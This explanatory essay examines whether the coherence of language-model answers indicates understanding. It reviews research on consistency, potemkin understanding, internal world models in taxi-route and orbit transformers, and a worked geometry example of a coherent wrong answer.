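# Consistency versus understanding in language models: why coherent answers can be wrong

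## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write essays, proofs and computer programs in response to requests in ordinary language. Critics often say that these models give coherent answers without understanding the task. On this view, a model that misinterprets a request applies the same misinterpretation at every step, so its answer is complete, orderly and confident but addresses a different question from the one the person asked.

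The essay *Coherence and Cogency* describes models as "coherence machines, not truth-checkers". Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that a coherent explanation from a model is not a reliable sign of understanding, though people usually take it as one. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, reach much the same conclusion from experiments on models that write code. These authors don't all mean the same thing by "coherent", which makes the claim harder to test.

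### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system picks one of these words at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and calculates new probabilities for the next word. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The system repeats this process until the answer is finished.

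The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is everything before the next token, including the person's request and whatever the model has written so far. So a sentence the model has already written helps determine the next one, just as the request does, whether or not that sentence is true.

Prediction can produce answers because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the word "Charles" is a likely continuation, and "Darwin" is a likely continuation after that.

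A setting called the temperature controls how far the random draw strays from the likeliest token. The network gives each token $w$ a raw score $s(w)$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises "all" in the example above from 0.44 to about 0.58. At $T = 0.1$ it reaches about 0.95, and as $T$ approaches zero the model picks the most likely token every time. In an example from the teaching slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, always taking the most likely token continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while drawing from the full distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel". Many systems therefore draw at random from only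 the more likely tokens, so the same question can still get different answers on different runs.

Models acquire their probabilities in stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to make the actual next token more probable. Then they train it on examples of instructions with good responses. After that, they show it pairs of responses to the same request, where a person or another model has preferred one, and train it to favor the preferred response. Finally, they give it problems with checkable answers, such as sums and logic puzzles, and reward it for correct answers.

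Models learn to reason at length in that last stage. In reasoning mode, a model writes a long chain of working before its final answer. It generates the working in the same token-by-token loop, then continues from that working to produce the answer.

The later stages of training grade a whole response rather than one word at a time, which makes models more flexible, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*. But they still grade each response on its own. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* by writing out the standard objectives. Training on examples maximizes $\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives each example response $y$ to its request $x$. Training on rewards maximizes the expected reward for a response to $x$. Neither objective compares what the model tells different people,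 and Pres and colleagues want developers to add a term that does.

### The claim in four premises

With that picture in hand, the criticism comes apart into steps:

1. Training rewards text that fits its context.
2. Fitting the context is not the same as being right about the task.
3. A model that misreads a task therefore builds a coherent answer on the misreading.
4. Such an answer carries no internal sign of its error.

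Call the result a coherent error: a wrong answer whose parts agree with one another, so that reading it alone reveals no contradiction.

Philosophers have long discussed the gap in premise 2. Beliefs cohere when none contradicts another and some support others. A belief corresponds to the world when things are as the believer takes them to be. Some philosophers have held that being true just means belonging to a coherent system of beliefs. The standard objection is that two systems can each be free of contradiction and still contradict each other, so at most one of them describes the world correctly. For example, a suspect's story about being at the cinema can be coherent even if he was somewhere else. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, between "self-consistency" and "reality-alignment", and treats both as necessary for trusting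 a model's reasoning. Coherence does count as evidence when the parts come from independent sources, like witnesses who haven't spoken to each other. The sentences of a model's answer aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones as input.

The "world" that a language model's answer has to fit includes what the person wanted. An answer can be true in every line and still address a different question from the one the person meant.

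Premise 1 says that training rewards fit. This is true of pretraining by construction, but much less clear for the later stages. Training with a checker that accepts only the correct sum rewards correctness. If such training improved accuracy well beyond the tasks it graded, premise 1 would describe only part of how models learn. Cases where human or automatic graders miss an error and give a well-made answer good marks support the premise.

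Another, subtler objection is that predicting text well might require keeping track of what is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a tiny model to show how this could happen. In their data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. The model predicts better if it separates the two, so it learns to do so.

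Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) put 59.0% of the probability on the correct solution and the rest on all the errors the generator could have produced, combined. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, which is no preference after controlling for completion length. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters also split about evenly between the truth and a consistent false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, the model preferred the false solution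 in 72% of pairs.

In this setting, prediction weakly filters out disorderly falsehoods but not orderly ones, as one would expect from the first two premises. The pattern doesn't always hold, since one false rule of a different design did lose to the truth, and Krestnikov can't explain why. The paper also withdraws three claims from its first version. It makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and also go through later stages of training.

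A model can fit its data well and still give incorrect answers, but the more interesting question is how often this happens. Good prediction by a model that lacks the rule behind the data supports premise 2. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, a news report on research from 2024, gives the example of a model that could predict valid moves in Connect 4 nearly every time without understanding any of the rules. If accurate prediction in some domain reliably led to correct answers to unfamiliar questions about it, the premise would still be true there but would matter little.

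**Does a misreading lead to a coherent answer?** This premise is an empirical claim, and its "therefore" is too strong. Text that fits its context could fit the request well enough to expose the misreading. A model could also ask what the person meant, although Jurafsky and Martin report that models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. A case in which the model follows a wrong reading consistently to the end of its answer would support the premise.

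Richter and Papadakis give a good example. The specification (a statement of what a result must satisfy) was a short request for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed items, such as whole numbers, decimals and words. It didn't explain what "maximum" means for such a list. The models repeatedly wrote code that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests that came with the task show that its author wanted the largest whole number. The code is soundly reasoned, but it solves a slightly different problem.

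A misreading that becomes inconsistent partway through an answer would count against the premise, and some people think this is the more typical failure. The post *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"* makes nearly the opposite complaint to *Coherence and Cogency*. It reports that models writing a proof will define a symbol to mean one thing and later use it as though it meant something incompatible. It compares this to a bag of photographs of parts of a map that nobody has assembled into the map. Each photograph is fine, but problems appear where two of them should meet. The post grants that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces. If that's right, contradictions should get rarer as models improve, and a larger share of the remaining errors may be coherent.

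Whether an answer shows any sign of its error depends on where one looks. If "internal" means within the text, a single contradiction there refutes premise 4 for that answer. *Shapes vs. Words* describes one such contradiction, in a geometry problem where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed correct coordinates for a solid and then described the solid wrongly. A reader with pencil and paper could have caught the mistake from the answer alone.

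Checking whether a model's answers vary across runs can miss a misread request, because the model may misread a vague request the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, which are no longer the leading models. They sampled programs repeatedly for each task and grouped them by behaviour. In three standard task sets, every sampled program behaved the same way and was wrong on over 10% of tasks in MBPP, 3% in HumanEval and 32% in LiveCodeBench. When they deliberately made the MBPP requests ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share could exceed 50%. Without the right answer to compare against, these cases look the same as those where the model settles on the right reading.

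Richter and Papadakis count any wrong behaviour that recurs in every sample as a wrong interpretation, so their percentages also include ordinary bugs that a model makes every time. The percentages are therefore better evidence that repetition fails to expose errors than that all of these errors began as misreadings.

### Four kinds of consistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of "consistency". Some authors leave it undefined, and existing definitions sometimes contradict each other. Four senses matter for the claim, and an invented example will help distinguish them. Someone tells a model that a conference runs from 3 March to 10 March in a hall that costs £90 a day, and asks how many days they need the hall for. The correct answer is eight, but the model subtracts three from ten and gets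 seven.

- *In-context consistency* is agreement of what a model writes next with what already stands in the prompt or its own earlier text. Having written "seven days", the model goes on to give the cost as £630.
- *Agreement across samples* is how often a model gives the same answer when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. In twenty fresh conversations, the model answers "seven" nineteen times.
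- *Consistency across questions* is whether answers to different but logically related questions can all be true together. The model says that the conference lasts seven days, but in another conversation it lists the dates of the conference and there are eight.
- *Generator-evaluator consistency* is how often a model, judging its own output, confirms that the output has the property someone asked it to produce. The model proposes 3 to 11 March as an eight-day booking, then looks at that booking afresh and counts nine days.

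This model does well in the first two senses and badly in the last two. Another model might answer "seven" on half its runs and "eight" on the rest, and work out a matching cost each time. It would have in-context consistency but little agreement across samples. A third might always take "to 10 March" to mean that the hall is free again on the morning of the 10th. It would answer "seven" every time, leave 10 March off its list of dates, and judge its own bookings correct when it checked them. This model would be consistent in all four senses, but its bookings would be a day short and the organiser couldn't get into the hall on 10 March.

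OpenAI's gpt-4o shows something like the first of these patterns. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that it made the same mistakes however they phrased the prompt, even in a different language. But it often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts drew on the same information. Rewording a question is the easiest test of consistency across questions, and a model can pass it but fail harder ones.

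Pres and colleagues write these relations as a function $\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$, which takes two requests and the model's two responses. It returns 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not, without reference to the correct answer. If the requests are two questions about the conference, $\phi$ measures consistency across questions. If the second request asks the model to judge its first response, $\phi$ measures generator-evaluator consistency.

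Correctness is separate from consistency. Novikova and colleagues note that a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* found that even agreement among many different models does not reliably mean that they are right. Confidence is also separate. It refers either to the tone of an answer ("you will certainly need seven days") or to a probability that the model attaches to it, and an answer can be tentative even if the model gives the same figure on every run.

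Of these terms, fluency is the easiest to mistake for coherence. A fluent paragraph can still contradict itself, and "3–10 Mar = 8 days" is correct though it is barely a sentence. Researchers' scoring rules sometimes combine the two. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes a grading instruction that defines coherence as readable, grammatical language with a consistent train of thought. The grader must ignore whether the claims are true but mark down contradictions, so the score mixes fluency with part of in-context consistency. Richter and Papadakis use "coherent" for agreement across samples, and Anthropic drew complaints for using "incoherence" to mean the part of a model's error that varies at random.

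*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) uses consistency to test understanding, by checking whether a model's answers stay the same when the form of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. The test seems sound but limited. Someone who understood the conference would say eight however the organiser worded the question, so a model whose answer changes with the wording has missed something. But a model that always gives the same answer might have understood the question, or it might be making the same mistake every time.

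## What understanding would add, and what tests for it have found

If consistent answers don't prove understanding, critics who say that models lack it need to say what it would add. Most tests look for one of two things:

1. Someone understands a concept if they use it correctly wherever it applies.
2. Someone understands a situation if their answers about it all come from one model of that situation, and not from separate fragments of knowledge.

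Researchers call the model in the second definition a *world model*. It can be as small as a street map or a picture of who is sitting where. Both definitions concern what a person or machine can do, regardless of whether it has any inner experience.

Suppose a student can correctly define the sunk cost fallacy as carrying on with something only because of what one has already put into it. The student then sees a friend finish a course that she has paid for and still enjoys, and calls that a sunk cost fallacy. By the first definition of understanding, the student doesn't understand the concept, or understands it only in part, and being able to define it counts for little. That seems right. The second definition helps explain the mistake. The student has memorised a sentence and formed a rough habit of applying the term, but hasn't connected the two.

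Both definitions are too strict. Nobody uses a concept correctly every time. A poet who knows what a haiku is will sometimes miscount the syllables, and most people would call that a slip, because the poet would spot it on rereading. The second definition is also too strict because people who know a subject well use several models of it. The blog post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* gives the example of biologists who use rules of thumb to work out what a hormone does to a person, although they also know the chemistry. They still understand hormones, because they know which model to use and when. Their models only need to agree where they overlap.

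A single model can be wrong, just as a coherent story can. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a consistent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

### Models that define a concept and then misuse it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested the first definition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a short exam can show that a student has understood a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, and will also define the word wrongly. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

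They put this formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \implies \ f = f^*$$

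A person who gets everything in $S$ right must have the concept right. If a model gets everything in $S$ right but still has the wrong interpretation of the concept, it has "potemkin understanding". Each string it then gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages. Exams written for people are valid tests of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

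In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they didn't.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as its keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use the concept in three kinds of task. The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of those tasks that it got wrong, doubled for classification because guessing would be right half the time.

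| Task | What the model had to do | Published rate | Answers wrong | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Generation | Write an example that meets extra constraints | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The doubling has a reasonable purpose: it puts a model that guesses at 1 and a perfect model at 0. Critics have complained that it inflates the results, and it does make the published table easy to misread, since a rate of 0.55 looks like 55% of answers wrong when the true figure is about 28%. Only the classification figures were doubled, however. The models failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks, so one critic was mistaken to halve all three columns, which would bring those two down to 20%.

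A more serious complaint is that no people took the test. The argument depends on how well people can apply a concept they can define, and Mancoridis and colleagues assume the answer. Students often memorise definitions for exams. If people who can define the sunk cost fallacy also misapply it a quarter of the time, then a definition isn't a keystone and these failures aren't potemkins. Some of the tasks were also hard. One asked for a three-by-three game with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), which plenty of economics students would get wrong on the first attempt.

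Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this. They give examples, picked for the purpose, of mistakes they think people wouldn't make. They also enlarged the keystone so that, to pass, a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed this harder test did only slightly better on further questions. This partly answers the objection, since the test no longer relies on definitions alone, but it still doesn't show how people would have done.

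*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with models on everyday reasoning problems. Changing a single word was enough to change the accuracy of both, even when the two versions seemed to require the same world model. Inattention and guesswork did not fully explain people's errors. These problems differ from those in the Potemkin study, so the comparison is indirect, but it casts doubt on the assumption that human misunderstandings are few and orderly.

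The third problem is the answer key. For psychological biases, the models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct label. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so a model that disagrees with the label hasn't necessarily misunderstood the term. The game theory examples came from economics PhD students and have clearer answers. On average, the seven models misclassified about 35% of the items on biases and 21% of those on game theory. DeepSeek-R1 had a much larger gap, with 41% and 9%. So some of the overall error rate probably reflects disputed labels.

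The study gives good evidence that these models could define concepts better than they could use them, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand concepts in ways no person would.

A model that misuses the concept of a slant rhyme might apply the same slightly wrong idea every time, or it might have several conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. They then showed each example to the same model in a fresh query and asked whether it fitted the concept. This measures generator-evaluator consistency. They call the failure rate "incoherence" and again double it, so that 0 means a model's judgments always matched its examples and 1 means they matched no more often than chance.

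The average score was 0.22, so models disagreed with their own examples about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. R1 almost never disagreed with its own examples, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. A model that consistently misunderstood the concepts would produce this pattern. But the generation tasks had extra constraints that the incoherence test lacked, so R1 may have understood the concepts and failed to meet the constraints.

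Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automatic test in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them, and then grades the answers, along with versions containing a deliberate mistake. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time (published as 0.62). In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the mismatch rate a lower bound on the potemkin rate, since a model may also approve wrong answers. This holds only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept, and a mismatch could also come from a badly worded question or a "mistake" that left the answer correct.

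### Testing for a single picture

The second definition needs a different kind of test: ask many questions about one situation and check whether the answers fit together.

Wolfram and Schein found that gpt-4o's mistakes survived rewording and translation but often changed when a substantially different question drew on the same information. In an invented example, a model might date a town to 1820 however anyone asks, but also say that the town is older than a neighbour it dates to 1810. The stability under rewording and translation means that the mistakes aren't random and have a stable source. The change between questions suggests that this source is smaller than a world model, such as a stored answer to one kind of question. Wolfram and Schein conclude that gpt-4o may not have a single universal world model. The stability across languages isn't general, because the survey by Novikova and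 colleagues cites research in which models gave different facts about the same thing in different languages.

Lin and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on relations so simple that a child could follow them. They took sets of 20 items, such as historical figures, and asked 12 models to compare every pair in both directions, which makes 380 questions. They drew each answer as an arrow. If a model answers that Ann was born before Bob, Bob before Cyd and Cyd before Ann, the arrows form a loop, and at least one of the answers must be wrong. To score a model, they put the $N$ items in an order that fits most of its answers, count the arrows that point backwards, $E_{\text{rev}}$, and divide by the largest number that there could be:

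$$I = \frac{|E_{\text{rev}}|}{N(N-1)/2}$$

With 20 items, a score of 100% means that 190 of the 380 answers point the wrong way.

GPT-4o scored 1.07% on recent figures such as Steve Jobs, or about two answers out of 380. On ancient and medieval figures, it scored 13.68%, or 26 answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% on the same set, and several smaller models scored more than 50%. Size didn't guarantee consistency. The large model Qwen3-235B scored about 75% on the positions of American cities, while GPT-4o made no inconsistent comparisons there. Many of the east-west mistakes happened because the models mishandled negative longitudes, as when comparing −82° with −91°.

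Lin and colleagues then invented a map, so that the models couldn't have memorised it, and put the facts in the prompt. When the prompt gave coordinates, GPT-4o made no mistakes. When it gave each object's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o got about 73% of the comparisons wrong. In this version, the reasoning model o4-mini got none of the east-west comparisons wrong and about 3% of the north-south ones. GPT-4o had some grasp of "east of", since it made no mistakes with coordinates, but it couldn't add up a long chain of steps, which o4-mini could work out before answering.

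A more recent test asks language models to describe a situation explicitly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models turned games into formal models that a computer can run. Of 134 valid formal models, only 28 matched the reference version exactly, and the most common fault was structure that the reference lacked. The researchers also repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, which should remove random variation, but only 4 of 45 pairings of a language model with a game matched the reference in all three runs. A mismatch isn't always a mistake. When all five language models departed from the reference on the same game, the most likely reason was that the game allows several reasonable descriptions. That is a less convincing explanation for differences between runs of the same prompt.

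These results count against the strong form of the claim, that models are fully coherent and lack only a connection to the truth. If that were so, a model could misread a situation, but all its answers would fit the same misreading. It might get Ann's date of birth wrong, but it would never put her both before and after Cyd. The models in these studies did contradict themselves, often on questions that need very little knowledge. A model can still be highly consistent within one conversation, because its earlier text is part of its input when it continues an answer, but separate conversations share no such text.

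This is partly good news, because contradictions reveal errors. Lin and colleagues took the correct order of the American states, reversed a few of the relations at random and recovered almost all of the original order from the rest. The method works when errors are scattered. If a model had reversed east and west throughout, its relations would not contradict one another, and the method would not detect the error.

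### Maps inside models that give directions

Inconsistent answers suggest that a model has no single picture of the situation, but they don't prove it, because a model could have one and still make mistakes when using it. The best evidence on this comes from research on small models that give directions.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW NE E". The models learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing a map, and nearly 100% of their predictions were legal.

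Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has a map. Their example is Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high, where a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

So they devised two tests. The *compression* test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation of one is also possible for the other, so a model with a proper map should treat them alike. The *distinction* test uses two routes that end in different places and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible from only one of them. They also forced detours on the models by replacing some of the chosen turns with other legal ones.

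| Routes used in training | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The models trained only on efficient routes nearly always found their way unless they were forced off course. The model trained on random routes handled detours far better. But when Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from that model's routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, which suggested that occasional random errors didn't fully explain the flaws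 in the model's map.

Tests of the chatbots of the time found something similar. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how to seat three people in three seats when the clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 for compression, which measures how consistently a model treats such equivalent sets of clues.

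Later researchers have improved on these models by changing how they build and train them, so poor maps aren't an unavoidable result of learning from sequences. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi task from using 48 layers, compared with 12 in the smaller of the original models. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training models to predict several turns ahead raised their compression scores, and a further change made them better at detours.

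**The random-walk model did contain a map.** In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what a transformer is processing. They searched for patterns that stand for particular intersections, and could read off 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

A model may not use a pattern that researchers can read in its activations, so they also edited the activations. They replaced the taxi's encoded position with that of an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the model's next turn led from there to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check whether the model encodes streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and looked at which other intersection's pattern became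 more active. It was the correct next intersection for about 77% of the streets they tested. They also found a "goal compass", a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The model produced an impossible map because it packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small number of dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The pattern for the taxi's true position is normally strong enough to stand out, but it weakens late in a ride if the destination is still far off. Another intersection's pattern can then take over, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal there but is illegal at the taxi's true position. Rides like this almost never occurred in training, where trips began about 9 moves from their destination. In the test that produced the map, the typical distance was 32 moves.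 Even in that test, only 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn, and strengthening the pattern for the correct position removed much of the probability of an illegal turn.

They also re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the model had correctly worked out that both routes ended at the same intersection. It still failed the test on 94 pairs, because the continuations led to the kind of long ride on which it loses track of its location.

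This changes what the original results mean, because the comparison with random errors ruled out random slips but not slips that cluster in particular conditions. A model can have one accurate map and still give inconsistent answers. This explanation doesn't necessarily extend to every model in the table. Beckmann and colleagues traced these failures in the random-walk model, which was always the best of the three. The shortest-path models failed when only a tenth of their turns were changed, and they may really have had poor maps.

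A model can predict orbits accurately without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets in orbit, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't involve distance at all.

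Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and before training the model had no information about which tokens were neighbours. It recovered the layout of space only roughly, and without distances it couldn't compute gravity. When Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it began to represent forces, as Newton had. This shows that a transformer can learn the deeper model by prediction. But they chose the restriction because they already knew that Newton's laws need only the recent past, and researchers wouldn't have such knowledge of a law that is still unknown.

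### The wider evidence for internal models

Before the taxi studies, the best-known evidence came from the board game Othello. The blog post *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes how Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer in 2022 to predict legal moves, then searched its activations for a model of the game. The orbit researchers trained models to predict the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but the moves it allowed were often exactly the legal ones, because the models had learned only as much about the board as they needed for the next move.

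Beckmann and colleagues found a similar simplification in the taxi model, which gives similar patterns to intersections with the same exits. They point out that this helps because the model's next turn is still legal even if it confuses two such intersections. Both findings make sense because a model trained to predict the next move gains most from distinctions that affect that move, so it learns those best.

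The evidence on full-sized language models is thinner and more divided. In *LLMs have “mental” models*, Robertson and Wolff borrowed a test from research on human reasoning. They showed language models drawings of pulley systems and asked how much each system multiplies a person's effort, which requires ignoring the parts that do no work. They argue that the language models build internal models of the pulleys. Quanta Magazine took the opposite view in 2025, reporting that generative AI appears to learn "bags of heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that don't form a coherent whole and sometimes conflict.

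These positions are closer than they seem. The same network could contain a good street map, a partial model of a game board and only rules of thumb for dates. Whether language models have "a world model" may therefore have a different answer for each subject.

### Wentworth's account of what is missing

John Wentworth, who compared language models to a bag of photographs of map pieces, gives the most detailed account of what the fragments lack. Wentworth presents it as a set of intuitions, not a theory. In this account, a model can chain together three or four photographs to answer a question, but it can't use information that is spread across many of them. For example, it would never produce the hypothesis that the continents were once joined, because that requires using the whole map.

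A second comparison is with a crystal that grows from several points at once, so its regions don't line up. A person who noticed the mismatch would go back and rearrange the pieces, while a model carries on. Wentworth explains that people often start with a picture of the whole and fill in the parts. Someone who draws an animal whose parts don't fit together probably wasn't copying from a picture in their head.

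Wentworth's critics mostly reply that people are inconsistent too. One describes playing a strategy game for dozens of hours while holding two contradictory beliefs about the value of food and industry. Another points out that students and professional mathematicians often prove something for objects with four properties, then apply it to an object that has only three of them. Wentworth's best answer is that people can notice such conflicts and repair them as they go, without needing a bigger brain, though Wentworth isn't confident that this is true. If it is, models lack the habit of checking for conflicts, and consistency is only a sign of that habit.

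The claim about three or four pieces now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026. A proof at that level has to keep its definitions fixed and its steps compatible throughout. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since developers can train models on problems with checkable answers. A model that stays consistent in a proof could still contradict itself about dates or family trees.

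A similar dispute followed *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, which argues that language models hold many partial models of the world and switch between them like an improvising actor changing roles. One reader objected that training better explains why language models invent facts, because it rewards them for attempting an answer instead of admitting ignorance. The author accepted that the theory doesn't explain everything, but still held that the implicit models of the world are "a bunch of fragments".

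The taxi research offers an alternative to the fragments view, since that model had the whole map but lost track of its position. The two explanations suggest different remedies. One reader proposed that a model writing a proof should keep a running list of its definitions and check each new step against it. The list should help a great deal if the model has a complete picture but loses track of where it is. If the model has only fragments, the list would keep its use of symbols consistent, but it would still not understand why the theorem is true.

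## Geometric mistakes that hang together

Geometry is a good place to look for coherent errors because its answers don't depend on opinion. A solid has a definite number of faces, whereas psychologists can disagree about whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism. A wrong description of a solid can also pass many checks. For example, its counts of corners, edges and faces can be consistent with each other even though they belong to a different shape.

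### Two tetrahedra

*Shapes vs. Words* gives an example that came from playing with magnetic tiles. It uses a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. Two of the faces are equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, and the other two are right-angled triangles whose shorter sides have length 1. The models had to describe the shape formed by gluing two of these tetrahedra together along a right-angled face.

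Two tetrahedra have eight triangular faces in total, and gluing them along a face hides two, leaving six. The result is usually a triangular bipyramid, which is two three-sided pyramids joined at their bases, and most of the sampled answers were "triangular bipyramid". But here two of the six triangles lie in the same plane and form a square, so the correct answer is a square pyramid.

A standard check on such a description is Euler's formula. In any solid without holes, the number of corners ($V$), minus the number of edges ($E$), plus the number of faces ($F$), equals 2:

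$$V - E + F = 2$$

| Description | Corners | Edges | Faces | $V - E + F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square pyramid (correct) | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Triangular bipyramid (the common wrong answer) | 5 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron (a rarer wrong answer) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

All three descriptions satisfy the formula. It can't separate the top two because they differ only by a line. If you draw a diagonal across the base of the square pyramid, which is the correct solid, and count it as an edge, you add one edge and one face. The total stays the same, and the counts now match the bipyramid's. Checking the volume or surface area wouldn't help either, since the line changes neither.

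The check that works is whether any two faces lie in the same plane. If the corners of the glued face are at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the solid's other two corners are at (½, ½, √2/2) and (½, ½, −√2/2). Every corner except (0, 0, 0) satisfies $x + y = 1$, so those four lie in one plane and form the base.

Someone could solve this without coordinates by finding the angle between the two right-angled faces of a single tetrahedron. These faces share their longest side, whose midpoint is √½ away from each of the two opposite corners. Those corners are 1 apart, and ½ + ½ = 1, so the angle is exactly 90° by Pythagoras' theorem. Gluing puts two such angles side by side, and they add up to 180°, so the surface is flat.

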